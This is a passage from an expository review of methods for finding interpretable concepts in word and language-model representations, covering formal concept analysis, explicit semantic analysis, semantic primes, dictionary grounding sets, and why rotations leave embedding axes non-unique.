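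For tourism, FCA had a precision of 29% and a recall of 65%, for a combined score (their harmonic mean) of 40.5%. The best of four methods that cluster nouns by similarity scored 33.3%. For finance, FCA scored 33.1% and the best clustering method scored 26.9%. FCA scored higher mainly because it produced more concepts, which gave each hand-made group a better chance of having a match. When the methods produced similar numbers of concepts, FCA was still ahead, but on tourism its lead on a related score shrank from six points to one or less.

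These results show that lattices capture part of how people organise a subject, but most learned groups match no hand-made group closely. Cimiano and colleagues note that some of the similarities in the texts are accidental. They also treated each noun as having only one meaning. The learned concepts have verbs as labels, and some have no better name. "Joinable" could become "activity", but English has no ordinary noun for everything one can rent.

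The lattice stayed manageable in size because each noun occurs with few verbs. In the tourism data, a noun had on average 178 of the 9,738 possible attributes, so 98% of the table was empty.

### Combining lattices with latent semantic analysis

Codocedo, Taramasco and Astudillo (2011), in *Cheating to achieve Formal Concept Analysis over a large formal context*, worked with a more difficult table, which recorded which of 120 terms occurred in each of 4,565 articles on software architecture. Its lattice had 170,606 concepts and took about 48 minutes to compute. They therefore used LSA to replace the articles with 60 axes, and treated each axis as an object in a new table. This reduced the lattice to 6,309 concepts or, with a stricter rule for filling in the table, to 1,207. The whole calculation took less than a minute.

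Only 3,029 of the 6,309 sets of terms in the smaller lattice also occur as intents in the original lattice, so the smaller lattice is not simply a selection from the larger one. The rule for filling in the table is also questionable. It assigns a term to an axis only if the term's loading falls in a narrow band around the axis's average. This excludes the terms with the largest loadings, which people usually use to interpret an axis.

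Codocedo and colleagues compared the result with a thesaurus written by experts. Of the 120 terms, 50 matched an entry exactly and 25 partly. But Codocedo and colleagues had chosen the terms by hand before building the lattice, so the matches are weak evidence of whether the lattice groups them sensibly. Some relations between terms did correspond to entries. For example, "design" and "pattern" are separate terms in the lattice, and the thesaurus has the entry "design pattern".

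### Noise and the yes/no threshold

Small errors in a table can change its lattice. Title c5 contains "user-perceived". If a program treats this as a single word, c5 no longer contains "user". The concept with the intent {user} then disappears, and the concept about response times loses the word "user". "Response" no longer implies "user", but "user" now implies "system".

One remedy is to keep only concepts whose extents include some minimum share of the objects. Codocedo and colleagues call this an iceberg lattice, and warn that it can hide new topics that few articles mention yet. Another is to measure a concept's stability, the share of all subsets of its extent that have the same intent. The extent {c2, c5} has four subsets, including the empty set and the whole set. Two of them, {c5} and {c2, c5}, have exactly "user", "response" and "time" in common, so the stability is 0.5. The "survey"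 concept has a stability of 0.25, because it depends on both its titles. But the sensible concept for "graph" also has a stability of 0.25, so the measure does not separate good concepts from accidental ones.

Most data on language consist of counts or probabilities, and turning them into yes-or-no attributes requires a threshold. Cimiano and colleagues kept a noun-verb pair if the noun made up a large enough share of the words that filled the same grammatical role with that verb. Their best threshold for tourism was 0.005, and at 0.7 and above no two nouns shared an attribute. They also tried to fill gaps in the data by letting very similar nouns share their verbs, so that verbs found with "car" also counted for "bike", but this made the hierarchies worse in both subjects.

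The number of concepts depends partly on the threshold researchers choose for keeping terms. In *Large Language Model and Formal Concept Analysis*, Boissier, Sen and Rychkova (2026) analysed the full text of 40 research papers and kept a term for a paper only if the paper used it unusually often. One threshold left 1,602 terms and 666 concepts, and a stricter one left 343 terms and 96 concepts. They chose a threshold in between, which left 625 terms and 175 concepts, because it kept the vocabulary varied and the number of concepts manageable.

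Graded tables avoid the sharp cutoff by letting an object have an attribute to some degree. Belohlavek and Vychodil (2013), in *Discovery of factors in matrices with grades*, again used formal concepts as factors for such tables. With this method, a researcher must choose a scale of degrees and rules for combining them.

### Lattices from language models

A language model can supply the table itself. Xiong and Staab (2025), in *From Tokens to Lattices*, used BERT, a model trained to fill in hidden words in a sentence. They gave it sentences with gaps for an animal and for something the animal can do, filled one gap, and recorded the probability of each candidate for the other. They combined the results from three wordings into one probability *p* for each pair, and rescaled its logarithm to lie between 0 and 1. A pair counts as a yes if

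$$\frac{\log p-\log p_{\min}}{\log p_{\max}-\log p_{\min}}>\alpha$$

where the minimum and maximum are those of the whole table. A threshold *α* of about 0.6 worked best.

They tested the method on regions and their official languages, animals and their behaviour, and diseases and their symptoms. The task was to decide which formal concepts each object belongs to. The best F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were 0.71 for regions, 0.65 for animals and 0.61 for diseases. General versions of BERT failed almost completely on diseases, where the best result came from a version trained on biomedical texts. A simpler method that compares the vectors of objects and attributes reached at most 0.23 for regions but 0.63 for animals, where the probabilities therefore offered little advantage.

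The resulting lattice contained concepts with no common name, such as regions where both German and French are official languages. Xiong and Staab see this as an advantage over tests that look only for concepts people have already named. But people had chosen the lists of regions and languages, and any table with both languages would have a formal concept for the regions where both are official. The experiment mainly shows that BERT had learned many of the facts in the table.

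Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, extended the idea to the vectors inside newer models. Each attribute *m* gets a direction *d* and a threshold *τ*, and an object *g* with the vector *v* has the attribute if

$$v_g\cdot d_m\ge\tau_m$$

The product on the left measures how far the vector extends in the attribute's direction. The threshold therefore divides the space in two, and the objects that have several attributes lie where the corresponding regions overlap. Xiong proved that the objects and attributes form a concept lattice. Any yes/no table of objects and attributes forms one, so the proof does not show that a model organises its knowledge this way. Evidence for that has to come from how well the directions match real attributes.

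To test this, Xiong took words from WordNet, a database that arranges English words from general to specific, and had the language model GPT-4o list attributes and decide which words have them. Xiong then used labelled examples to determine the direction for each attribute. In three models with seven or eight billion parameters, the directions recovered the attributes with average F1 scores of 78 to 83% for animals, plants and food, and 70 to 75% for events and cognition. Random directions scored 45 to 50%. Predicting which words are more general than others was harder, with scores of 57 to 77%.

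Xiong also combined concepts. The join of "dog" and "wolf" gave sensible generalisations such as "predator" and "canine". The meet of "horse" and "zebra" gave "horse", "pony" and "stallion", but no animal is both a horse and a zebra, so a true meet would be empty. The operation seems to find words near both inputs rather than their logical intersection.

Both studies started with attributes that people or another model had written down. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) instead used attributes learned by sparse autoencoders, which are small networks trained to rebuild a language model's activations from a few active units at a time. The objects were 168,964 tokens (words or pieces of words), and a token had an attribute if it activated the corresponding unit. This threshold is less arbitrary than the others because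 most units are at exactly zero for most tokens.

They then looked for simple human concepts, such as "begins with b". For each letter, they took the unit that responded to the fewest tokens while still responding to at least 70% of those beginning with the letter. This unit closely matched the letter in only 5% of cases. The unit for "b" also responded to "getBean" and "listBox", so it seemed to represent something like "b near the start". The units also rarely preserved the nesting of concepts. Every word that begins with "st" also begins with "s", but only 0.8% of 58,104 such pairs had units that were nested in the same way.

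The units did have some order of their own. A held-out test used pairs where most of one unit's tokens also belonged to another fairly specific unit. In 70% of these pairs, the broader unit stood for a more general concept, as "news media" does for "Reuters" and "CNN". Zhang and colleagues concluded that the model's concepts are close to human ones but rarely match them exactly. A lattice can therefore describe a network's concepts exactly and still differ from the one people would draw.

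### The five requirements

A concept lattice preserves all the information in its yes/no table, but not all the information in the counts or vectors behind it, because the threshold discards differences among the values it turns into yes. Each table has exactly one lattice, but researchers who choose different thresholds, objects or attributes will get different lattices from the same texts.

The full lattice is far from minimal. There may be several smallest sets of factors, as the nine titles show. The smallest set of formal concepts whose joins produce all the others is unique, but each of its members is generated by a single object. In the Bellcore table, this set has one concept for every title, so choosing it comes close to keeping the original data.

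FCA does best on the last two requirements. Each formal concept has its own definition, which anyone who understands the attributes can read without knowing the other concepts or choosing any axes. But a readable definition doesn't guarantee a useful concept. The "survey" concept, for example, joins two titles only because they use the same word in different senses.

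## Concept sets drawn up by hand or from dictionaries

Readers can tell that titles c2 and m4 use "survey" differently. People could therefore choose a set of concepts first, then describe words and texts in terms of it. Such a set would be interpretable from the start, but it is hard to choose one without being arbitrary and to find out whether vectors computed from text are related to it.

### Thesauri and WordNet

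Concept mining has traditionally relied on a thesaurus such as WordNet. A program looks up each word of a document, picks one of its listed senses, and treats that sense as a concept. Synonyms then count as the same concept, and WordNet's links from specific to general words allow the program to match a text about dogs with one about horses because both are about animals.

The weak point is choosing which sense of a word is meant. Gabrilovich and Markovitch (2014), in *Wikipedia-based Semantic Interpretation for Natural Language Processing*, point out that thesauri contain too little information about each sense for a program to choose well. According to Egozi, Markovitch and Gabrilovich, in *Concept-Based Information Retrieval using Explicit Semantic Analysis*, a search engine that chooses the wrong sense is likely to do worse than one that does not choose at all. Thesauri also have few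 proper names, new words, slang or technical terms. A general thesaurus would probably lack "EPS", which appears in the Bellcore titles, and its entry for "minors" is more likely to cover the sense of children than the one from graph theory.

Milne and Witten (2008) list how well several methods' scores correlate with people's judgments of how related two words are. The correlation was 0.33 to 0.35 for measures based on WordNet, 0.55 for one based on Roget's Thesaurus, and 0.56 for LSA, whose axes have no names.

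### Semantic primes

Leibniz imagined an "alphabet of human thoughts" containing only concepts that no definition can make clearer. It would be much shorter than a thesaurus, which lists tens of thousands of senses without building some from others. The linguist Anna Wierzbicka has been looking for this alphabet since the 1960s. As Wierzbicka (2021) recounts in *"Semantic Primitives", fifty years later*, her list grew from 14 members in 1972 to 61 by 2006 and 65 in 2014, when she and Cliff Goddard concluded that it was complete. The members, called semantic primes, include I, YOU, SOMEONE, THINK, WANT, GOOD, BAD, NOT and BECAUSE.

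The method is to define words in simpler words until no further step is possible. Goddard (2002) defines "envious" this way in *The Search for the Shared Semantic Core of All Languages*. An envious person feels something bad because of a thought about another person: something good happened to them and not to me, this is bad, and I want such things to happen to me too. Native speakers can test the definition by substituting it for the word and checking whether the meaning stays the same. A word is a candidate prime if many definitions need it and nobody can define it without circularity. It must also have a counterpart in every language, though this may be a phrase or one sense of an ambiguous word.

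None of these tests is conclusive. Goddard acknowledges that one can never prove a word indefinable, only that every attempt to define it so far has failed. The test across languages is also biased, because linguists have taken a list derived mainly from English and other European languages and looked for counterparts elsewhere. The first large study of this kind tested 39 primes, mostly in non-European languages, and found counterparts for almost all of them. Ideally, linguists would work out the primes of many languages separately and then compare the lists, but Goddard says nobody has done this.

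The most disputed prime is HAVE PARTS. Some linguists say that Warlpiri, an Australian language, has no word for "part". Wierzbicka replies that its speakers can say a body has many "things", such as a head, arms and legs, and that "things" here means "parts". This is reasonable for Warlpiri, but it makes the general claim that primes are universal hard to refute, since almost any language will have some phrase that conveys the idea in the right context. The linguist Ken Hale accepted that people share basic concepts but doubted that every language has words for them all. Nicholas Evans thinks languages share a core of primes and each adds some of its own, which would mean there are many overlapping sets of primes.

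Riemer (2006), in *Reductive Paraphrase and Meaning*, objects to the idea that definitions need an absolute scale of simplicity. Suppose a Georgian chemist who speaks almost no English wants to explain the Georgian word for water, and writes "H2O". The explanation works because the listener already knows the formula, even though the formula is no simpler than the word. Riemer concludes that a definition succeeds when its terms are familiar. Supporters of primes can answer that the primes are innate and so familiar to everyone, but the success of the definitions doesn't show that the primes are innate.

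In practice, 65 words are also too few to work with comfortably. Many definitions rely on meanings that are not themselves primes, which Goddard (2016) calls semantic molecules in *Semantic molecules and their role in NSM lexical definitions*.

Even a correct and complete list of primes would not be a basis for word vectors, because members of a basis combine by weighted addition, whereas primes combine by grammar. "I did something bad to you" and "you did something bad to me" contain the same primes in the same amounts, so a weighted sum of primes would be the same for both. Many primes are also among the most common words in English, to which LSA gives little or no weight.

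### The smallest defining vocabulary

Wierzbicka and Goddard write their own definitions. Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé and colleagues (2014), in *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries*, instead used the existing definitions in four English dictionaries to calculate the smallest number of words a reader would have to know to learn all the others by looking them up.

They represented each dictionary as a graph, with an arrow from every word in a definition to the word it defines. They ignored word order and function words, and kept only the first meaning of each word as a noun, verb, adjective or adverb. A set of words is a grounding set if a reader who knows them can learn every other word by reading definitions in the right order.

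In an invented dictionary of six words, "good" means "not bad", "bad" means "not good", "large" means "not small" and "small" means "not large". "Mediocre" means "neither good nor bad", and "medium" means "neither large nor small". No definition uses "mediocre" or "medium", so a reader need not know them in advance. Removing such words until every remaining word appears in a remaining definition leaves what Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues call the Kernel, which here is "good", "bad", "large" and "small". Every dictionary has exactly one Kernel.

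The Kernel is still larger than necessary, because someone who knows "good" can look up "bad". But a reader who knows neither will go round in a circle. Blondin Massé and colleagues proved in *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) that a set of words is a grounding set exactly when it contains at least one word from every such circle. The invented dictionary therefore has four smallest grounding sets, or MinSets, each made up of two words, one from each pair of opposites. The dictionary gives no reason to choose "good" and "large" over "bad" and "small". Twenty separate pairs would give more than a million MinSets.

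For real dictionaries, the results were:

| Dictionary | Words (first meanings) | Kernel | MinSet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 25,132 | 2,241 | 373 |
| Longman | 31,026 | 2,326 | 452 |
| Merriam-Webster | 91,388 | 10,955 | 1,396 |
| WordNet | 85,195 | 9,802 | 1,094 |

Finding a MinSet is NP-hard, so the figures for the two larger dictionaries may be slightly above the minimum. The Cambridge and Longman dictionaries are for learners and are meant to define every word using about 2,000 common ones. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues found that neither keeps strictly to its list, but that a few hundred well-chosen words would be enough to define the rest of each dictionary.

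Each dictionary has a vast number of MinSets, all of the same size, much as the Bellcore table had more than one smallest factor set. Each dictionary has only one Kernel, but it is larger than a MinSet.

The Kernel has some psychological basis. Between 65 and 90% of it is a Core, which consists mostly or entirely of one large group of words that lead to one another through chains of definitions. On average, people learn Core words younger and use them more often than other words, but the differences are modest. Every MinSet that Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues computed mixes Core words with words from the rest of the Kernel, which are more concrete on average.

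However, these sets consist of words, and a word can stand for more than one concept. *Approaching the Source of Symbol Grounding with Confluent Reductions of Abstract Meaning* (2025) explains that earlier studies kept only each word's first definition to avoid working out which sense of a word a definition uses. If "tree" occurs in the definition of a mathematical term, the graph connects that term to the plant. Correcting such links could change the size and members of the MinSets.

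### Wikipedia articles as dimensions

Explicit semantic analysis (ESA) uses concepts defined by people as the dimensions of a vector space. Gabrilovich and Markovitch treated each Wikipedia article as one concept, so every dimension has a title from the start. They chose Wikipedia because it covers a wide range of topics that people recognise, with a text for each, and because volunteers keep it up to date. At the time, the English edition had nearly a million articles.

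The text of the articles determines the vectors. If word *i* occurs *c* times in article *j*, its weight on that dimension is

$$w_{ij}=(1+\ln c_{ij})\,\ln\frac{n}{n_i}$$

where *n* is the number of articles and *n*ᵢ the number that contain the word. The weight is zero if the article does not contain the word. Gabrilovich and Markovitch then rescaled the weights to correct for differences in length, and set very low ones to zero. The vector of a text is the average of its words' vectors.

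Treating the nine Bellcore titles as articles gives a small version of ESA. Before rescaling, "system" has a weight of 1.10 on c2 and c3, and 1.86 on c4, where it occurs twice. The result is the original table with different weights, so "human" and "user" still have a cosine of 0 because they share no title. ESA avoids this problem by using so many long articles that related words usually share some, while LSA does so by merging dimensions.

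The results are easy to read. For the headline "Bernanke takes charge", the strongest dimensions include Ben Bernanke, Federal Reserve, Alan Greenspan and monetarism. "Mouse" has high weights on articles about rodents and on those about computing, and "screen" on articles about windows and on those about computers. In "I purchased a mouse and a screen", the two words' weights on computing articles reinforce each other. Egozi and colleagues also found odd results. A headline about a new Jaguar model produced Nissan Micra, because one version of the Micra took its styling from a Jaguar.

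ESA's relatedness scores also matched human judgments better than those of earlier methods. In *Computing Semantic Relatedness using Wikipedia-based Explicit Semantic Analysis*, Gabrilovich and Markovitch reported a correlation of 0.75 for pairs of words, up from a previous best of 0.56, and 0.72 for pairs of texts, up from 0.60. They attributed the improvement to the use of concepts that people had defined.

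*The ESA retrieval model revisited* (Anderka and Stein, 2009) disputed this explanation, which it called the "concept hypothesis". According to this hypothesis, ESA works because each document in its collection describes one concept, distinct from those of the other documents. If so, replacing the articles with documents that are not about single concepts should make ESA worse. *Collection-Relative Representations* (Stein and Anderka, 2009) tested several replacements, including Wikipedia articles merged at random in groups of ten, Reuters news stories, and vectors of random numbers.

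They used two tests. One compared ESA's similarity scores for 50 news documents with human ratings of all 1,225 pairs. The other, TREC-8, is a search task with 50 queries and 528,155 documents, scored by mean average precision, which is higher when relevant documents come near the top of the results. These are the scores with 10,000 dimensions:

| Source of the dimensions | News similarity (correlation) | TREC-8 search (precision) |
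|---|---|---|
| none (plain word matching) | 0.717 | 0.110 |
| Wikipedia articles | 0.784 | 0.160 |
| ten articles merged into one | 0.767 | 0.168 |
| Reuters news stories | 0.795 | 0.164 |
| Wikipedia, no extra weight for rare words | 0.724 | 0.141 |
| random numbers, no extra weight for rare words | 0.716 | 0.132 |

Merged articles and news stories worked about as well as proper articles. Most of Wikipedia's lead over word matching on the news documents disappears without the extra weight for rare words, which word matching also lacked. Random numbers should score close to plain word matching, because comparing texts with thousands of random directions nearly preserves the angles between the texts. They do on the news documents, but this does not explain why they did better than word matching on TREC-8.

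Egozi and colleagues replied that Anderka and Stein had tried only one task, on a tiny and uniform set of news documents, which might favour dimensions made from news. Much of this objection does not apply to the TREC-8 results, which come from a different task and a far larger collection. But Egozi and colleagues are right that article titles are more useful to a person who wants to know why two texts matched.

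ESA's accuracy is not evidence that its dimensions are the concepts that make up meanings, because a space whose dimensions are mixtures of ten unrelated articles performs about equally well, and nobody would call such a mixture a concept. The names of ESA's dimensions come from Wikipedia's editors, and removing them would hardly change the scores.

Gabrilovich and Markovitch call their concepts a "canonical" space, meaning a fixed frame of reference, but the concepts are not canonical in the stricter sense of being unique, complete and atomic. Federal Reserve and Chairman of the Federal Reserve are separate dimensions with much in common, and the set changes whenever someone adds an article. Gabrilovich and Markovitch advised adding the article dimensions to ordinary word counts when sorting documents into categories, because discarding the words made results worse.

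### Rated features

Psychologists have long described concepts by the features that people list for them. In one study, volunteers listed properties of a car, and 18 said that it has four wheels. Such lists usually cover a few hundred concrete nouns, and many of the properties are themselves complex concepts.

In 2016, Binder and colleagues proposed a more systematic set of 65 features, each for a kind of experience that neuroscientists have linked to specialised processing in the brain, such as colour, loudness, pain, duration, harm or happiness. Volunteers rated 535 English words on each feature from 0 to 6. "Dog" scored 5.4 for vision and 0.4 for cognition, while "love" scored 0.8 for vision and 4.5 for cognition.

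Chersoni, Santus and colleagues (2021), in *Decoding Word Embeddings with Brain-Based Semantic Features*, examined whether word vectors contain this information. They took ten kinds of vector, including several versions of word2vec and average vectors from BERT, and fitted a linear map from each kind to the ratings. The map predicts a word's rating on feature *m* from the numbers *e* in its vector:

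$$\hat r_m=b_m+w_{m1}e_1+w_{m2}e_2+\dots+w_{mn}e_n$$

Chersoni and colleagues tested a map on each word by fitting it to the other 533 words (one spelling appeared twice in the original list) and predicting all 65 ratings of the word left out. For each feature, the predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.69 to 0.77 with the real ratings, depending on the vectors. Random vectors gave a correlation of about zero. They also compared each predicted list of ratings with the real lists for all 534 words. With BERT, the best model, the right word was the closest match 30% of the time and among the ten closest 76%.

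The maps predicted social, causal and cognitive features best. They predicted most sensory features less well, and spatial and temporal features especially poorly. Chersoni and colleagues suggest that people learn what things look and feel like largely from experience, which text conveys only in part. The maps also left 41 to 54% of the variation in the ratings unexplained, so they recover Binder's features only roughly.

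Even a linear map that predicts ratings perfectly would not show that the vectors' own axes represent the features. Suppose that each vector has two numbers and that a word's rating for "pleasant" is their sum. A word at (3, 1) then has a rating of 4, and both numbers are needed to calculate it. If the axes are replaced with one pointing north-east and one pointing north-west, the same word is at about (2.83, −1.41), and its rating is 1.41 times the first number. The rating now depends on a single axis, although the words have not moved relative to one another. A linear map predicts the ratings perfectly in both cases because its weights can be fitted to either pair of axes.

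A successful map from word vectors to a feature shows that some direction in the space corresponds to that feature, but people had to supply the feature and several hundred rated words to find that direction. Testing whether an axis is meaningful by itself requires examining that axis, for example by asking people to spot an unrelated word mixed in with its top words.

The maps also leave most of the space undescribed. Chersoni and colleagues got good results by first reducing each vector to 30 combinations of its numbers, chosen to help predict the ratings. For a vector with 300 dimensions, the 65 predicted ratings therefore depend on only 30 independent directions, and differences between words along the other 270 don't affect them.

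## Uniqueness: why one space has many bases

In the earlier example of ratings for "pleasant", changing the axes changed which numbers represented the rating, but not the words' positions relative to one another. A few lines of algebra prove that the same is possible in any space of word vectors.

### Why every rotation fits equally well

Methods like LSA approximate a table *X* by the product of two smaller tables. *W* has a row for each word, *C* has a row for each context, and both have *k* columns, one for each axis:

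$$X\approx WC'$$

Take any invertible table *R* with *k* rows and *k* columns. Invertible means that another table, *R*⁻¹, undoes its effect, so multiplying by both changes nothing. Then

$$(WR)(R^{-1}C')=W(RR^{-1})C'=WC'$$

The new word vectors in *WR* and the matching new context vectors have the same product as the old ones, so they fit the data equally well. But each new axis is a mixture of the old axes, and there are infinitely many choices of *R*.

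If *R* is a rotation, the cosines between words also stay the same. A rotation satisfies *RR*′ = *I*, where *I* is the table that changes nothing. For the vectors *u* and *v* of two words, written as rows,

$$(uR)(vR)'=uRR'v'=uv'$$

This is the sum of products in the numerator of the cosine formula. Setting *v* equal to *u* shows that lengths don't change either.

Suppose, for example, that "surfing" has the vector (0.6, 0.8) and "sailing" has (0.8, 0.6). Both have length 1, so their cosine is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. One might call the first axis "sea" and the second "sport", and read each word as a mixture of the two. Now turn the axes by 45 degrees:

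$$R=\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

"Surfing" moves to about (0.99, 0.14) and "sailing" to (0.99, −0.14). Their cosine is still 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96. But the first axis now looks like a single concept, "water sports", and the second like a minor contrast between the two words. We can't use cosines to choose between this reading of the axes and the earlier one, because they are the same in both.

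Other invertible tables keep the fit but change the cosines. In the two-dimensional Bellcore space, the cosine between "human" and "user" is 0.89 when the word loadings are multiplied by the singular values. It is 0.86 when the word and title loadings are each multiplied by the square roots of the singular values, and 0.82 when only the title loadings are multiplied by the singular values. The product of the tables is the same in all three cases. Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, found that splitting the singular values equally worked much better on tests of meaning than giving them all to the words, but they had no theoretical explanation for this.

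### What singular value decomposition settles

SVD removes this freedom by requiring more than a good fit. Its axes must be orthogonal for words and for titles, and each word axis must pair with exactly one title axis. If we turn the first two Bellcore axes by 45 degrees on both sides, the singular values between them become

$$R'\begin{pmatrix}3.34&0\\0&2.54\end{pmatrix}R=\begin{pmatrix}2.94&-0.40\\-0.40&2.94\end{pmatrix}$$

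The fit is unchanged, but the entries of −0.40 link each word axis to both title axes, so this is no longer an SVD. If the two singular values were equal, these entries would be zero after any rotation, and SVD would not determine a unique pair of axes.

SVD orders its axes by how much of the table they account for, which depends on which documents are in the collection. If Bellcore had issued every graph theory memorandum twice, the axis dominated by "graph" and "trees" would come first, ahead of the one dominated by "system" and "user", even though no word would have changed its meaning.

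### Factor rotation in psychology

Psychologists faced this problem decades before LSA. In factor analysis, they give many people many tests and look for a few underlying factors, such as verbal and mathematical ability, that explain the scores. *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference* (Rohe and Zeng, 2020) describes how Louis Leon Thurstone tried to make each factor a "scientifically meaningful category". Charles Spearman and others objected that a rotated set of factors would fit the data equally well.

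Thurstone's answer was simple structure, a rotation that leaves as few nonzero loadings as possible, so that each test depends on only a few factors. He found his rotations by hand, using his own judgment, and checked them by plotting the factors in pairs. In a convincing plot, most points lie near the centre or along two streaks, and the axes follow the streaks. If the points fill a circle evenly, no position of the axes is convincing.

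In 1958 Henry Kaiser published varimax, a formula that lets a computer choose the rotation. If *b* is the loading of item *i* on axis *l*, and there are *n* items, varimax maximises

$$\sum_l\left[\frac1n\sum_i b_{il}^4-\left(\frac1n\sum_i b_{il}^2\right)^2\right]$$

The expression in brackets is the variance of the squared loadings on one axis. It is large when a few items have large loadings and the rest have loadings near zero. When applied to the words' loadings on the first two Bellcore axes, varimax rotates the axes by only about 8 degrees. The puzzling loading of "system" on the graph theory axis shrinks from −0.17 to −0.08, but the loading of "user" grows from 0.06 to 0.11.

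Different formulas can favour different concepts. An older one, quartimax, maximises only the sum of the fourth powers of the loadings. For "surfing" and "sailing", this sum is 1.08 on the original axes and 1.92 on the turned ones, so quartimax selects "water sports". Varimax instead selects "sea" and "sport", because its score is about 0.04 on the original axes and zero on the turned ones. Kaiser complained that quartimax often produces one general factor. The two formulas give the same result when applied to the axes of an SVD, because the term that distinguishes them is constant there.

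Rotation may also make some axes clearer and others less clear. *Imparting Interpretability to Word Embeddings while Preserving Semantic Structure* (2018) describes a measure of interpretability whose total over all dimensions stays the same under any rotation. However, this is a property of one measure. Even with a fixed total, people may find a few clear axes more useful than many vague ones.

### Three dimensions of word meaning

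Factor analysis also produced one of the best-known proposals for the dimensions of meaning. In *The Measurement of Meaning* (1957), Osgood, Suci and Tannenbaum assumed that meanings are points in a space and looked for the smallest number of orthogonal axes that describe it. Participants rated concepts such as "father" on seven-step scales between opposites, such as happy and sad or hard and soft. Many scales measured almost the same thing. In an earlier study of social stereotypes, "fair-unfair", "kind-cruel" and "honest-dishonest" belonged to a group of scales with correlations of 0.90 or more.

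The three main factors were evaluation (good or bad), potency (strong or weak) and activity (active or passive), in order of how much of the variation in the ratings they explained. The choice of scales affects this order. When Osgood took the adjectives that students used most often, evaluative scales were overrepresented and many minor factors were impossible to identify. A later study therefore took its scales from Roget's Thesaurus.

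In *Ousiometrics*, Dodds, Alshaabi and colleagues (2021) argue that other axes describe this space better. They analysed ratings of more than 20,000 English words and phrases for valence, arousal and dominance, which correspond to evaluation, activity and potency. Valence and dominance were not independent, with a correlation of about 0.49. Dodds and colleagues found that four contrasts lie in one plane, like compass directions: bad-good, weak-powerful, gentle-aggressive and safe-dangerous. A fifth contrast, structured-unstructured, forms the third dimension.

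A plane needs only two axes, so the same plane can be described by goodness and aggression or by power and danger. Dodds and colleagues prefer power and danger, partly because these axes fit how often people use the words. Safe words are more common than dangerous ones in large collections of English text. This reason for choosing the axes comes from word frequencies, not from the ratings that define the space.

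Language models have a similar space with somewhat different axes. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) compared human ratings of 301 words on 28 scales with the words' positions along corresponding directions in Google's Gemma models. The models' strongest component was again evaluation, and the third was roughly activity. But the second contrasted words like "plain" with words like "spicy", which is closer to vibrancy than to potency. Comparing components one by one can make two similar spaces look more different than they are. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) instead compared whole three-dimensional spaces using canonical correlation analysis, which gives the same result whichever axes describe each space.

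### The table hidden in word2vec

Word2vec learns by prediction and never builds a table of counts, but Levy and Goldberg showed that its vectors implicitly factorise one. In the version they analysed, each word and each context word has its own vector. For every real pair in the text, the program draws *k* random pairs, and it learns to tell the real ones from the random ones. From the product *x* of the two vectors, it estimates the probability that a pair is real as

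$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Suppose a pair occurs *a* times in the text and is expected *b* times among the random pairs. The best estimate is then *a*/(*a* + *b*), which requires *e*ˣ = *a*/*b*. If # stands for a count and *N* is the total number of pairs in the text, *b* is *k* × #(*w*) × #(*c*)/*N*, so

$$x=\log\frac{\#(w,c)\,N}{\#(w)\,\#(c)}-\log k$$

The first term, pointwise mutual information, measures how much more often two words occur together than chance predicts. If a pair occurs 100 times where chance predicts 10, and *k* is 5, then *b* is 50 and *x* is log 2, or about 0.69.

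This result is exact only if the vectors have enough dimensions to give every pair its ideal value. With fewer dimensions, word2vec approximates these values, more accurately for frequent pairs. In both cases, the predictions depend only on the dot products of word and context vectors. Applying the same rotation to all the vectors leaves these products unchanged, so the training objective does not favour any one set of axes.

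If texts are mixtures of topics, several different sets of topics can give every word the same probability in every document. Freyaldenhoven (2026), in *When Can We Work in Embedding Space?*, shows that the distances between word vectors are still the same whichever set one assumes, provided the vectors exactly match a suitable table of how often words occur together. The data can therefore determine how similar two words are without determining which topics explain that similarity.

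One can still choose axes that reappear after retraining. The principal components of a set of vectors are the orthogonal directions along which the vectors vary most. *Rotations and Interpretability of Word Embeddings* (2017) found that the first principal components of Russian word vectors were easy to interpret and almost unchanged when the model was retrained.

### Directions learned in order

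Training may make some directions more natural than others. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, studied a simplified word2vec that uses the same vector for a word and for its role as context. They also replaced the training objective with an approximation that is accurate for small vectors. With one natural weighting, this model factorises a table with the entries

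$$M_{ij}=\frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\tfrac12(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)}$$

where *P*ᵢⱼ is the probability of finding words *i* and *j* together, and *P*ᵢ and *P*ⱼ are their separate probabilities. An entry is −2 if the words never occur together, zero if they do so as often as chance predicts, and close to 2 if they do so far more often.

Starting from very small random vectors, the model learns the principal directions of this table one at a time. The learned strength of each direction stays near zero, rises quickly and then levels off. Directions that are stronger in the table rise earlier, after a time roughly inversely proportional to their strength in the table.

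Karkada and colleagues trained the simplified model and ordinary word2vec on two billion words of Wikipedia, using 200 dimensions. The two models learned similar directions. The simplified model solved 65% of a set of word analogies, and word2vec solved 68%. The researchers interpreted the three strongest directions as biography, government and geography. In word2vec, the words nearest the first direction were names such as "jones" and "scott", and those nearest the eleventh were military terms. The hundredth direction had no obvious meaning, and its nearest words included "il", "northern", "worker" and "ireland".

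They call these directions the fundamental features that the model learns. The name fits these directions better than it would fit arbitrary axes, because anyone who uses the same texts and settings should find nearly the same ones. But the directions don't line up with the individual numbers in a vector, because the random starting values determine their orientation relative to those numbers. Their order reflects their strength in the data, and biography, government and geography are common topics on Wikipedia. Even a simple relation such as the one between "went" and "going" depended on several directions.

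In carefully structured data, the strongest distinction can also be the most general. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018) describes a network that learns to separate animals from plants before it separates birds from fish or flowers from trees. The split between animals and plants explains more of the training data because it applies to every item.

In *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025) looked for meaning in combinations of directions. They argued that an idealised language model's vectors reflect, up to a rotation, the singular value decomposition (SVD) of a table showing which words can follow which contexts. In a small artificial data set, the strongest direction separated animals from plants. The second separated mammals from other animals, but among the properties of plants it separated growth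 from reproduction.

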